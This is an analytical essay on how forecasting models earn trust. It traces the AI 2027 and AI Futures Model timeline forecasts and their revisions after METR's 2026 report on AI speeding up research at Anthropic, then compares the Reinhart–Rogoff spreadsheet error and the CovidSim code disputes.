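In their first reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo called the forecast the "least bad" model available and challenged critics to build a better one. Titotal declined because he expected that his own forecast would also be shaky and that giving a specific year would make readers overconfident.

Titotal accepted rough models as an intellectual exercise, but he objected to presenting one as rigorous research, attaching it to a gripping story and promoting it on podcasts. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and he says he has seen people base life decisions on the forecast. The simulations, graphs and 80% intervals could easily make those people think the dates came from data, although the most important inputs were guesses. He wrote that physicists expect a model to have a strong theoretical justification or a record of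 matching the evidence before anyone relies on it, and that this one had neither. He advised people to make plans that would hold up across very different futures.

One commenter argued that the expectations of thoughtful people with good track records are real evidence, and so is an extrapolated trend. The problem, in this commenter's view, is that a model with enough adjustable inputs can make those expectations look like the result of extrapolating a trend. The commenter did not accept being the least bad forecast as a defence, because weaker rivals do not change how much a forecast rests on data.

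Lifland accepted part of this, and agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. He had thought it obvious that any such forecast relies on judgement. He also hesitated to add a prominent warning because he feared readers would dismiss the work altogether, though he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. The warning appeared in December 2025, eight months after publication, and says the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

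The team chose the scenario's date before the published models existed. It relied on Kokotajlo's median, which was 2027 when the writing began, and a crude early version of the gaps method. The gaps argument later persuaded Kokotajlo to move his median to 2028, but by then it was too late to rewrite the story, according to a comment by one of the scenario's authors under *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*. A footnote on the front page explained that the story showed roughly the most likely year and that the authors' medians were somewhat later.

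One argument for publishing is that people cannot avoid betting on the future of AI. The AI Futures Project gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades. Ignoring AI in that decision means assuming that it will change little for a long time. If everyone has to guess, it is better to show the parts of the guess so that other people can find what is wrong. The project also says that errors of this size are normal in a young field, and cites the mistaken inputs in Davidson's model.

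*The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the plans he recommends, ones that suit every future, may not exist in AI policy, because the best work depends on whether someone expects drastic change in three years or thirty. It also argues that saving less for retirement or delaying having children for a few years is a reasonable hedge against a real possibility. That may be so for one person, but it doesn't answer titotal's complaint that the forecast looked firmer than it was, since how much to hedge depends on how firm the forecast is.

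Zvi thought the episode showed the system working, since a public mistake had drawn a public correction. But the economist Tyler Cowen took it as confirmation that warnings about AI catastrophe need traditional peer review and formal modelling. A journal's referees might have asked for the missing equations or a check against past data, but they would not necessarily have read the code, which contained the bug.

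Publishing the code did not guarantee that anyone would find the errors, though. In *The practical value of flawed models*, one reader recalls opening the simulation earlier and setting the chance of accelerating growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, but not noticing the other problems. Titotal at first planned to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail. He read the code only because the scenario kept spreading, and by then a video about it had millions of views.

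## The AI Futures Model and its revisions through 2026

On 31 December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its 2025 timelines code with the AI Futures Model, which visitors can run on its own website. The project revised the model in April and August 2026 and published new forecasts each time. In November it reported that the model had badly underestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research, and it brought its August forecasts forward by a year or more, less than three months after issuing them.

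### How effective compute connects the three stages

The model simulates the leading AI company. The first stage, in which the company automates its coding, ends with the Automated Coder. The program defines this as an AI system that could do as much coding with 5% of the company's computing power as all its programmers could without AI.

In the second stage, AI catches up with people in research taste, the judgement needed to choose a direction, pick experiments and learn from the results. The stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher, so the company no longer needs human researchers. The third stage is the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors by themselves. Some runs reach superintelligence within months, while in others the explosion ends early and further progress depends on more computing power.

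The same equations apply in all three stages. The central quantity is effective compute, *E*, which the model measures relative to present-day training methods. The share of coding tasks that AI can do depends on *E* through an S-shaped curve:

share automated = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(log *E* − *m*)))

Here *m* is the midpoint of the curve, *k* sets how abruptly automation happens and *L* is the ceiling. The authors set *L* slightly above 1 because, if it were exactly 1, the curve would approach 100% without reaching it, and people would always do some coding tasks better than AI.

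AI and human programmers together produce the company's coding labour, which lets it run more experiments. Experiments also need computing power, which the company divides in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable. The resulting research improves software, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better software raises *E*, and the cycle repeats.

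The forecast also depends on how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. Cotra and Davidson had estimated training requirements partly from the human brain. The AI Futures Project instead extrapolates the time horizons that METR measures. Each forecaster picks the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the program finds the effective compute at which the trend reaches it. Kokotajlo picked three years of work at an 80% success rate. The forecast uses time horizons only to estimate this compute requirement.

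After full automation, the pace depends largely on one ratio, *b*. If research taste is the only thing improving, *b* is the time AI's research speedup takes to double divided by the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes six months (an invented figure) and *b* is 0.7, four doublings take about 15 months. As with the shrinking doublings in the 2025 code, infinitely many would fit into a limited time, here 20 months. If *b* is 1.2, each doubling is slower than the last, and four take about 32 months.

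The project's 2025 takeoff model had a *b* of about 0.7 at median parameters. The new median is 1.2, but 38% of runs have a *b* below 1, and 17% have one no higher than the 2025 figure. A company can still speed up when *b* is above 1, because its computing power is growing and AI is taking over more of the coding.

At median parameters, the new program also put the superhuman coder in December 2031, nearly five years later than the 2025 code did. About two of those years came from giving AI a smaller effect on research before coding is fully automated. An error in the old code had exaggerated that effect.

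### What visitors can change

The website has five sliders for the parameters that most affect the results. An advanced section contains more parameters, along with checkboxes that turn off parts of the model. A clickable diagram links to an explanation of each equation.

titotal had criticized the 2025 forecast for assuming that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. Visitors to the new page can remove that assumption. When one reader did so, making time horizons grow at a steady rate relative to effective compute, the Automated Coder did not arrive until 2042. Kokotajlo made the same change to his own parameter set and got 2034, five years later than before. When he also adopted the recent doubling time of about four months, the date moved back to 2030. The cost of the disputed assumption therefore depends on the other settings, so a visitor who moves one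 slider learns its effect only for the parameter set already loaded.

METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) describes the AI Futures Model as complex but finds its conclusions "fairly robust to simplifications". METR's smaller model is most sensitive to how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how slowly automation spreads. METR is most uncertain about how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute translates into the automation of real tasks. A simpler model that makes similar assumptions about automation would share the larger model's errors there, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

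### Lifland's model output and his own forecast

Each author publishes both the model's output with their own parameter set and an all-things-considered forecast. The two can be far apart, as Lifland's were at release.

| | Output with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's all-things-considered forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of the Automated Coder | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| 90th percentile for that date | 2062 | 2085 |
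| Chance of superintelligence within one year of the Automated Coder | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of superintelligence within three years of it | 43% | 60% |

Lifland gave two main reasons for the later dates. The model assumes that the supply of training data keeps pace with algorithms, and he thought that data might run short. He also expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. He had made the same allowance in 2025 and was glad of it, but made a smaller one this time because the authors had tested the new model more thoroughly.

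He moved takeoff in the other direction, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. These adjustments are judgements, but his supplement lists the ones he considered. A reader can accept his parameters without accepting the year and a half he added.

Moving a forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes makes it more accurate only if the mistakes tend to make the model's dates too early. In 2025 they did make the dates too early. In 2026 they made the dates too late, so the allowance moved Lifland's forecast further from the one he held at the end of the year.

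In December 2025, Kokotajlo's intuition was that events would unfold roughly as in *AI 2027*, perhaps a year or two late. The model gave later dates, and he decided his intuition was probably wrong. He mostly followed the model, then added a year, which put his median for the Automated Coder in 2030.

### April 2026: faster doublings

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adopted version 1.1 of METR's time-horizon estimates, released in January, which showed a faster trend than version 1.0. It also added results for the new systems Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo lowered his median for the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

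In a simple calculation, Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time mattered more than his lower horizon requirement. Suppose an AI system has a one-hour horizon and every doubling takes the same time. Reaching three years of work, or 6,000 hours, takes about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at 5.5 months each. Four-month doublings reduce this to 50 months, and lowering the requirement to one year reduces it further to 44, so the shorter doubling time accounts for about three-quarters of the reduction. The effect is smaller in the full model because later doublings are already shorter.

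Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The previous medians of late 2029 and early 2032 were already a little earlier than the 2030 and mid-2032 they had published in December. They may have made a small change in between, since the project archived a forecast dated 26 January.

The forecasters also used evidence from outside the model. The coding tool Claude Code had reached annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. They also considered how closely the world was following their own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July.

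The project did not say how much of the shift came from METR's new version, the new AI systems or the changed parameters. Rerunning the model with the old data and the new parameters would have separated these effects. The December release included such a breakdown in its comparison with the 2025 code.

### August 2026: speedup and revenue

The weakest part of the model was the choice of time horizon for the Automated Coder, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does. In December Kokotajlo said he would prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding, if the data existed. In August Lifland and colleagues added that method and a third based on revenue.

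The three-parameter calculator applies the speedup idea on its own. The full model uses the same estimates to set the shape of its automation curve. Today's speedup fixes one point on the curve, and the speedup's growth rate determines where the curve reaches 100%. The forecaster no longer has to choose a time horizon.

The revenue method links a leading company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the best AI systems gain about 15 points a year, so extending the trend gives tenfold growth every year. The authors expected a slowdown and assumed that revenue was growing five- to sevenfold a year. Each forecaster then chose the revenue at which coding would be fully automated and weighted the three methods.

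They also corrected the program's approximation that current progress was as fast as it would be if people did all the research, which was becoming less true as AI began to help. The approximation made the program underestimate how fast effective compute was growing, and therefore overestimate how much each increase had improved ability. Its simulations of the future did include AI's help, so effective compute grew faster in them and the Automated Coder arrived too early.

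Another change made the fastest takeoffs less likely. The earlier version applied software improvements immediately, but a company has to train a new AI system to benefit from most of them. The revised program simulates those training runs.

Lifland raised two parameters for research taste. The speed at which AI's taste improves went from 2.1 to 2.3, and the advantage of the best researchers over the median one went from 3.7 to 4. Both changes relied on an evaluation by P-Zero Research that was not yet public, so readers could change the values but could not examine the evidence for them. A reader who searched for the organisation found almost nothing, and someone familiar with the work confirmed that the evaluation was unpublished.

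From August, the authors also made every forecast assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, but some authors had assumed no such slowdown. April's dates may therefore differ from August's partly because they are based on slightly different assumptions.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median for the Automated Coder | 90th percentile |
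|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were each about half a year earlier than in April. A commenter pointed out that the two forecasters were not converging, though they shared a model and most of their evidence. Lifland said he found this somewhat concerning.

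When Halstead published his first parameter set, he expressed some of his adjustments as rules. To allow for automated chip production, he drew each run's maximum takeoff length from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. To allow for delays that the model misses, he gave a quarter of the runs a minimum takeoff length of six months. Anyone with his runs could repeat these adjustments exactly, which isn't possible when a median is moved by intuition.

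### November 2026: a speedup that few runs had reached

On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team had spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the evidence included internal performance data, training compute, staffing, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI systems on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

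Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculating that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If 80% of a doubling is due to AI, measured proportionally, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, which fits their figure.

They compared this with their August forecasts. Kokotajlo's parameter set, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. The speedup was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although measurable progress in July had been at about three-quarters of the scenario's pace. AI's contribution to research had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of its starting point.

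A 1.7x speedup in overall research progress requires a much larger increase in each researcher's output, because experiments also need computing power. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the coding speedup was 2x. Ryan Greenblatt, whose private estimate had informed that figure, built a model in which researchers have to work about seven times as fast for AI to speed up overall progress by 1.6x.

### Keeping only the runs that matched

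The authors did not have time to rebuild the model, so they filtered its results. They kept the August program and its parameter ranges, ran many simulations, and discarded those that did not show a speedup of about 1.7 in November 2026. The remaining runs are the simulated futures consistent with METR's estimate. Epoch AI had similarly filtered the Full Takeoff Model by rejecting draws in which AI could already do more than it actually could.

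In the filtered runs, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, three months after the post. In August, Kokotajlo had estimated a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029. The authors compared the filtered result with several simpler calculations.

| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, only runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
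| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speedup gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Speedups that employees report for their own work | mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date for two reasons. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Further automation also speeds up progress in the surviving runs, an effect most of the simpler methods leave out.

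The model's design probably contributed too. The authors had correlated the parameters for coding and research taste, so runs with an early coding speedup also tend to have a fast takeoff. They had seen this effect in December 2025, when 35% of the runs in which the superhuman coder arrived in 2027 had a *b* at least as aggressive as the 2025 model's median, compared with 17% of all runs.

Adding a second condition, a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, then moved the predicted date later. Between May and November, the speedup's excess over 1 would have grown from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. In runs that only had to match the November figure, it had typically grown even faster.

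Filtering assumes that the model's structure is right and that the authors had only misjudged its parameters. A result to which the model gave less than 4% is also evidence against the structure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone had given a 10% chance to the structure being wrong, and that a correct model would have given 1.7x a probability of 20%, compared with 4% under the existing model. After seeing the estimate, that person should think the structure is wrong with probability

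(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 36%

The authors treated the February date with similar caution. Their all-things-considered forecast was that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The simpler calculations support the 2027 forecast without using the model, but they draw on much of the same evidence about Anthropic.

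To find out why the model had been wrong, the authors tried changing both its parameters and its structure. They described the analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One clue from the calculation with ECI points is that, if METR is right, each point had recently been adding more to the research speedup than earlier points had. The link between ability and automation was one of the two main uncertainties METR had identified in February.

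Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also treats the cause as open. He thinks AI might be helping more with coding than he had expected, or might be better at research itself. He updated strongly towards full automation coming soon, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion after it. The explosion depends on whether the feedback loop he and Houlden had modelled is strong enough, and the speedup at Anthropic is only indirect evidence about that.

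### The case against 2027

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings. His main objection to the November forecast concerns the last step, from automated AI research to AI that beats experts in every field. In the AI Futures Model, this step is another milestone on the same path. Many people who expect superintelligence later think it depends on overcoming outside obstacles, such as collecting data in fields other than AI research. Evidence from inside an AI company cannot settle that disagreement.

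He also thinks that more computing power for experiments could explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not experiment compute. In Greenblatt's model, twice the usual experiment compute makes progress 1.24 times as fast even if AI helps no more than before. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more computing power, so Anthropic has probably done this.

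This objection also applies to the structure of the AI Futures Model, which was released with a fixed split of computing power between training, experiments and AI coders. A company in the model therefore cannot respond to better AI researchers by moving computing power into experiments. Halstead had warned in August that the model's projections of computing power and staff dated from the previous December and were probably too low.

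The objection alone does not show that the August forecast was accurate. If extra experiment compute explains a factor of 1.24 of the twofold acceleration and AI explains the rest, AI's factor is 2 / 1.24, or about 1.6, which is still far above the model's forecast. Tadepalli thinks the two causes were about equally important. Each would then account for a factor of about 1.4, which would have been a much smaller surprise.

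His strongest evidence concerns how much AI helps each researcher. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal messaging system, employees reported speedups that had reached 12x by October. METR gave the polls little weight, but Tadepalli and others had used them to show that AI could account for the whole acceleration. He argues that a speedup of 7x would mean Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI systems. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of staff, which implies a speedup of about 1.3x. By his calculation, that would make overall progress only 10–12% faster, and he expects the true effect to be slightly larger. Anthropic might be further ahead than OpenAI, but the gap between 1.3x and 7x is too wide for that alone to explain.

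Others accepted the direction of the change but disagreed about its size. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought many forecasters were correcting an earlier failure, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, by contrast, calculated that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. Greenblatt helped with her modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her post, so her agreement with the AI Futures Project is not fully independent.

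### What the dated pages preserve

The project keeps each forecaster's distribution on its own dated page. In November the authors linked to Kokotajlo's page for 16 August so that readers could see the forecast the new evidence had contradicted. Visitors can also overlay different forecasters' curves and switch between milestones. The dated pages let anyone score the forecasts later, including the low probabilities that headlines leave out, without trusting the authors' memory of what they had expected.

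The links need upkeep, though. A note on the front page of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) directs readers to the latest forecasts but links to the page for 26 January 2026, which predates the April revision. The same front page advertises *AI 2040*, a scenario the project released after that revision.

Entering Kokotajlo's April parameters into the August version would give a different date, because the authors had corrected the approximation and added training runs. Reproducing the April result requires the April code and data as well as the April parameters.

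### Depending on METR

Much of the model's evidence comes from METR. METR's time horizons set the original coding milestone, its study of programmers gave Kokotajlo his lower bound for the present speedup, and its report on Anthropic led to the November forecasts. Only the revenue method, one of the model's three ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, largely avoids METR's data.

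Kokotajlo described the risks of this in December 2025. METR had measured task length by timing people, but those who did the longer tasks tended to be more skilled. METR's curve-fitting method can also give an AI system a shorter reported horizon after it improves on some tasks. He guessed that neither problem made much difference. He worried more that METR might stop measuring by 2027, because longer tasks cost much more to build and time. Forecasters would then be unable to tell steady growth from the start of an explosion.

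METR's revisions can also move the forecast when AI itself has not changed. Version 1.1 changed how METR estimates horizons, and its faster trend was one reason the authors gave for shortening the doubling time in April.

The November estimate is harder to check than the time horizons. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Lorica, the estimate of Anthropic's pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' AI systems.

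If AI's share of the acceleration stays at 80%, a pace of 1.4 implies an AI speedup of about 1.3, and the full range implies speedups from 1.08 to 2.3. Filtering on 1.3 would keep runs in which AI research was much less automated in November 2026. The February 2027 date therefore depends heavily on the choice of 1.7, which rests on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

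## The Reinhart–Rogoff spreadsheet and the CovidSim code

Readers of METR's report on Anthropic had to take its estimate on trust, and governments had relied on two earlier models in much the same way. The Reinhart–Rogoff spreadsheet featured in arguments for spending cuts, and CovidSim featured in the decision to lock Britain down. Outsiders examined the files of both models only afterwards.

### Growth above 90% debt

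In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt", a six-page note on public debt and economic growth. They sorted each country's years into four groups by the ratio of government debt to GDP. For 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009, growth averaged 4.1% a year in the group with the least debt and 2.8% in each of the two middle groups. In years when debt was above 90% of GDP, growth averaged −0.1%.

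Politicians who wanted to cut government borrowing often cited the paper. In his 2013 budget plan, which the House of Representatives passed, the Republican congressman Paul Ryan cited it as "conclusive empirical evidence" that debt above 90% of GDP harms growth.

Reinhart and Rogoff had posted their country data online, but outsiders could not tell from it which years and data series they had used. Herndon, Ash and Pollin, economists from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the published averages, failed, and asked for the working spreadsheet, as they describe in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013). Reinhart and Rogoff sent it on 4 April 2013, and the three economists posted a critique eleven days later.

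The most famous problem was a mistake in the formula for the averages. It covered rows 30 to 44, although the list of countries ran to row 49, so it left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. In the group with debt above 90% of GDP, the mistake excluded only Belgium's data. Austria and Denmark never had that much debt, and Reinhart and Rogoff had already left out the years when Australia and Canada did.

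The spreadsheet also excluded 1946–50 for Australia and Canada and 1946–49 for New Zealand, and the paper did not mention this. All three countries had debts above 90% of GDP at the time, and their economies were mostly growing fast. The spreadsheet kept 1946–49 for the United States, when the economy was shrinking as the country demobilised.

The last problem was the weighting. Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country's growth within a debt group and then averaged the countries, so a country with one year in the group counted as much as a country with 19.

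| Country | Years above 90% | Average growth in those years | Figure behind the published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5 | 3.8% | left out |
| Belgium | 25 | 2.6% | left out |
| Canada | 5 | 3.0% | left out |
| Greece | 19 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Italy | 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Japan | 11 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| New Zealand | 5 | 2.6% | −7.9% |
| United Kingdom | 19 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
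| United States | 4 | −2.0% | −2.0% |

The seven figures in the last column add up to −0.5, and dividing by seven gives the published −0.1%. New Zealand's entry is a single year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. That number was also miscopied as 7.9%. Counting all 110 years equally gives average growth of 2.2%.

### Dividing up the error

Herndon and colleagues recalculated the average with every combination of the three problems.

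| What the calculation includes | Average growth above 90% debt |
|---|---|
| None of the problems | 2.2% |
| Missing rows only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight per country only | 1.9% |
| Missing rows and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Missing rows and equal weight per country | 1.4% |
| Excluded years and equal weight per country | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the copying mistake | −0.1% |

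Each problem alone lowers the average by 0.3 points, but together they lower it by 2.2. The excluded years leave New Zealand with only one year, a very bad one, and the weighting makes that year a seventh of the result. Each problem's share of the error therefore depends on the order of correction. Averaging over all possible orders attributes about 1.0 point to the weighting, 0.9 to the excluded years, 0.3 to the missing rows and 0.1 to the copying mistake. By this measure, the missing rows and the copying mistake account for less than a fifth of the change.

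The weighting is also the easiest of the three to defend. Counting every year equally has its own drawback because, as Herndon and colleagues acknowledge, 19 consecutive years in Britain are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. With the full data, the choice of weighting hardly matters (1.9% against 2.2%). It had such a large effect in 2010 because years were missing from the data.

### What Reinhart and Rogoff conceded

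Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error at once. In their first reply, carried in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, they thank the critics and deny that the "regrettable slip" significantly affects the paper's central message. They "vehemently dispute" the charges of selective exclusion and unconventional weighting in a *New York Times* essay quoted in antidismal's *Debt, Growth and the Austerity Debate* (2013).

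On 5 May, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) published a formal correction, *Errata*. They calculate that restoring the missing rows raises the average from −0.1% to 0.3%. They blame a coding mistake for the absence of New Zealand's 1948 and 1949, so by their account part of the "selective exclusion" was also accidental. Restoring those two years as well gives 1.0% with the original New Zealand data, or 2.0% with a series from the country's own historical statistics, which dates a postwar boom differently. Averaging New Zealand's −2.2% for 1948, 1949 and 1951 with the figures for Belgium and the other six countries gives 1.0%, so that result still omits the early years of Australia and Canada.

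Reinhart and Rogoff defend leaving out some postwar years by arguing that war debts are unusual, because growth tends to be high when soldiers and factories return to civilian work. The argument is reasonable, but it applies equally to the United States, whose postwar years they included in the 2010 average. They treated those years separately in a 2012 paper.

Reinhart and Rogoff said that they had always relied more on medians, which a single bad year affects less. The original paper put median growth about one percentage point lower when debt was above 90% of GDP. In the errata, median growth is 2.9% for debts of 60–90% and either 2.5% or 1.9% above that, depending again on which New Zealand series is used. Herndon and colleagues cite the 2.5% figure, which shrinks the gap to 0.4 points, but with the 1.9% figure the gap is still a full point. The claim about medians is therefore uncertain,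 and the dramatic claim about average growth no longer holds.

### Why the first public CovidSim code was a cleaned-up version

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London published Report 9, which warned that Covid-19 could kill about half a million people in Britain if nobody acted. The report compared measures such as isolating the sick, closing schools and keeping people apart. The government moved to a lockdown within days, although Report 9 had not modelled that exact policy.

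The program behind the report, now called CovidSim, simulates millions of people in homes, schools and workplaces. When an infected person meets an uninfected one, the program draws a random number to decide whether the virus spreads. Results can therefore differ between runs, so the modellers average several.

Ferguson explained on Twitter on 22 March why outsiders could not yet use the program. *Better software, better COVID-19 research* (Jackson, 2020) reproduces the posts. Ferguson had written thousands of lines of undocumented code more than 13 years earlier to model flu, and new users would have needed several days of training that his team had no time to give. Programmers from Microsoft and GitHub were helping to document and reorganise the code. The reorganised version appeared on GitHub in April. Imperial had still not released the original in October, when Rice, Wynne and colleagues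 (2020) published their own rerun of the program in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*.

Ferguson's explanation accounts for the state of the code better than for the secrecy. Tidying the program before the report would have delayed urgent advice, but the team could have posted the old files unchanged, with a warning that nobody would answer questions about them. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist writing for Communications of the ACM, thought the reluctance to release the code had fuelled conspiracy theories.

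### What the software critics objected to

The best-known attack on the CovidSim code was *Code Review of Ferguson's Model* (Denim, 2020), which an anonymous former Google engineer published on a website opposed to lockdowns. Denim complained that the program could give different results from identical inputs. Programs that use random numbers start from a "seed", and the same seed should produce the same sequence every time. A team at the University of Edinburgh had switched on an option that stores the simulated population in a faster-loading file, which should not have affected the results, but the forecast death toll after 80 days changed by around 80,000.

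Imperial's developers first attributed this to running the program on several processor threads at once. When the Edinburgh team found the same problem with a single thread, the developers traced it to how the program reset its seeds, and fixed it. Denim also pointed out that the project had no working regression tests, which rerun a program after each change to catch accidental differences. Denim wanted every paper based on the code retracted and all academic epidemiology defunded.

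The bug was real, but it does not justify those demands. A fault that changes the sequence of random numbers has much the same effect as choosing another seed, and averaging over many runs corrects for that. Rice and colleagues found that runs with different random numbers varied by about 5% in total deaths and by about five days in the timing of the peak. When cases double every three days, a five-day shift roughly triples the count on any given date, so two runs can differ greatly on day 80 and still end with similar totals. The lack of tests is a better criticism, because developers who expect results to vary between runs can easily miss a mistake that changes them.

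Academic critics reached a milder version of the same view. *Software engineering standards for epidemiological models* (Horner and Symons, 2020) compared the public code with the standards engineers use for aircraft and car controls. Horner and Symons found about 10,000 executable statements, half of them in one file, and hardly any checks on whether the inputs were plausible. Imperial had published no test plan and no specification of what the program should do. They cite evidence that software built this way typically contains at least ten times as many errors. This is a good reason to suspect errors in CovidSim, but it doesn't identify any. Wooldridge concluded that complaints about sloppy practice were perhaps justified but that the code was "not fundamentally flawed".

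### What the independent rerun confirmed

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, ran the public CovidSim code for Codecheck, a service he had co-founded that reruns the programs behind scientific papers. His certificate is dated 29 May (CODECHECK 2020). According to the University of Cambridge, his output files were identical to those Ferguson had produced with the same code, and most of the numbers were within 5% of those in Report 9.

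The developers, at the MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis, give three reasons for the remaining differences. The new results are averages of ten runs, the population data comes from an open source instead of a closed one, and the program now uses a single thread to assign people to schools and workplaces.

Eglen did not review the epidemiology, and his rerun would have reproduced any mistake in the code. Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* nevertheless said the check had confirmed the "quality" of the code as well as its reproducibility.

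A reader responding to *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* asked for a broader set of tests comparing the rewritten program with the original, because the two could differ in ways that appear only under rare conditions. In February 2021, a team of computational scientists in Amsterdam, London and Poznań, who had access to the closed original, partly answered the question of whether the two versions behaved alike. They reproduced Report 9's results exactly on Microsoft's Azure cloud service but could not on a Linux machine.

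Rice and colleagues used the public code to explain a strange result in Report 9's tables, where adding school closures to other measures, including isolating the sick and protecting the over-70s, increased total deaths. They separated the simulated cases by age and found that closing schools shrank the first wave, which left more people susceptible, and that later waves reached the elderly after the protections ended. They also noticed that one scenario's input file left out university closures, although Report 9 described them as part of the measure. Only someone with the files could have found this mismatch, which resembles the ones readers found between the *AI 2027* code and its write-up.

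### Varying nineteen of 940 inputs

The team from Amsterdam, London and Poznań mainly wanted to know how much the forecasts would change if the inputs were slightly wrong. They counted 940 parameters in CovidSim's input files, many of which, such as the vaccination settings, were not used to simulate Covid-19. With help from Imperial, they chose 60 to investigate. After trial runs, they kept the 19 that made a noticeable difference and gave each a range based on data or expert opinion.

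The team could not run every combination of inputs, because even three values for each of 19 inputs would give more than a billion combinations. They started with a coarse sample and added runs that varied the inputs that changed the result most. They made about 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios from Report 9, both combining isolation, household quarantine, social distancing and school closures.

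| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People each case infects at first (the reproduction number) | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly new intensive-care cases that switch distancing and closures on / off | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
| Average spread of the inputs, relative to their means | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Average spread of forecast deaths, relative to their mean | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Amplification | 3.1× | 2.0× |

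In the stricter scenario, Report 9 forecast 8,700 deaths over 800 days. The new runs averaged almost double that, and the unlikely worst cases were five to six times higher. Report 9's figure was near the bottom of the central 68% of outcomes, so if the ranges were right, there was roughly a five-in-six chance of more deaths than it forecast. In the looser scenario, a single run with the standard inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but runs with other plausible inputs did so in under 200.

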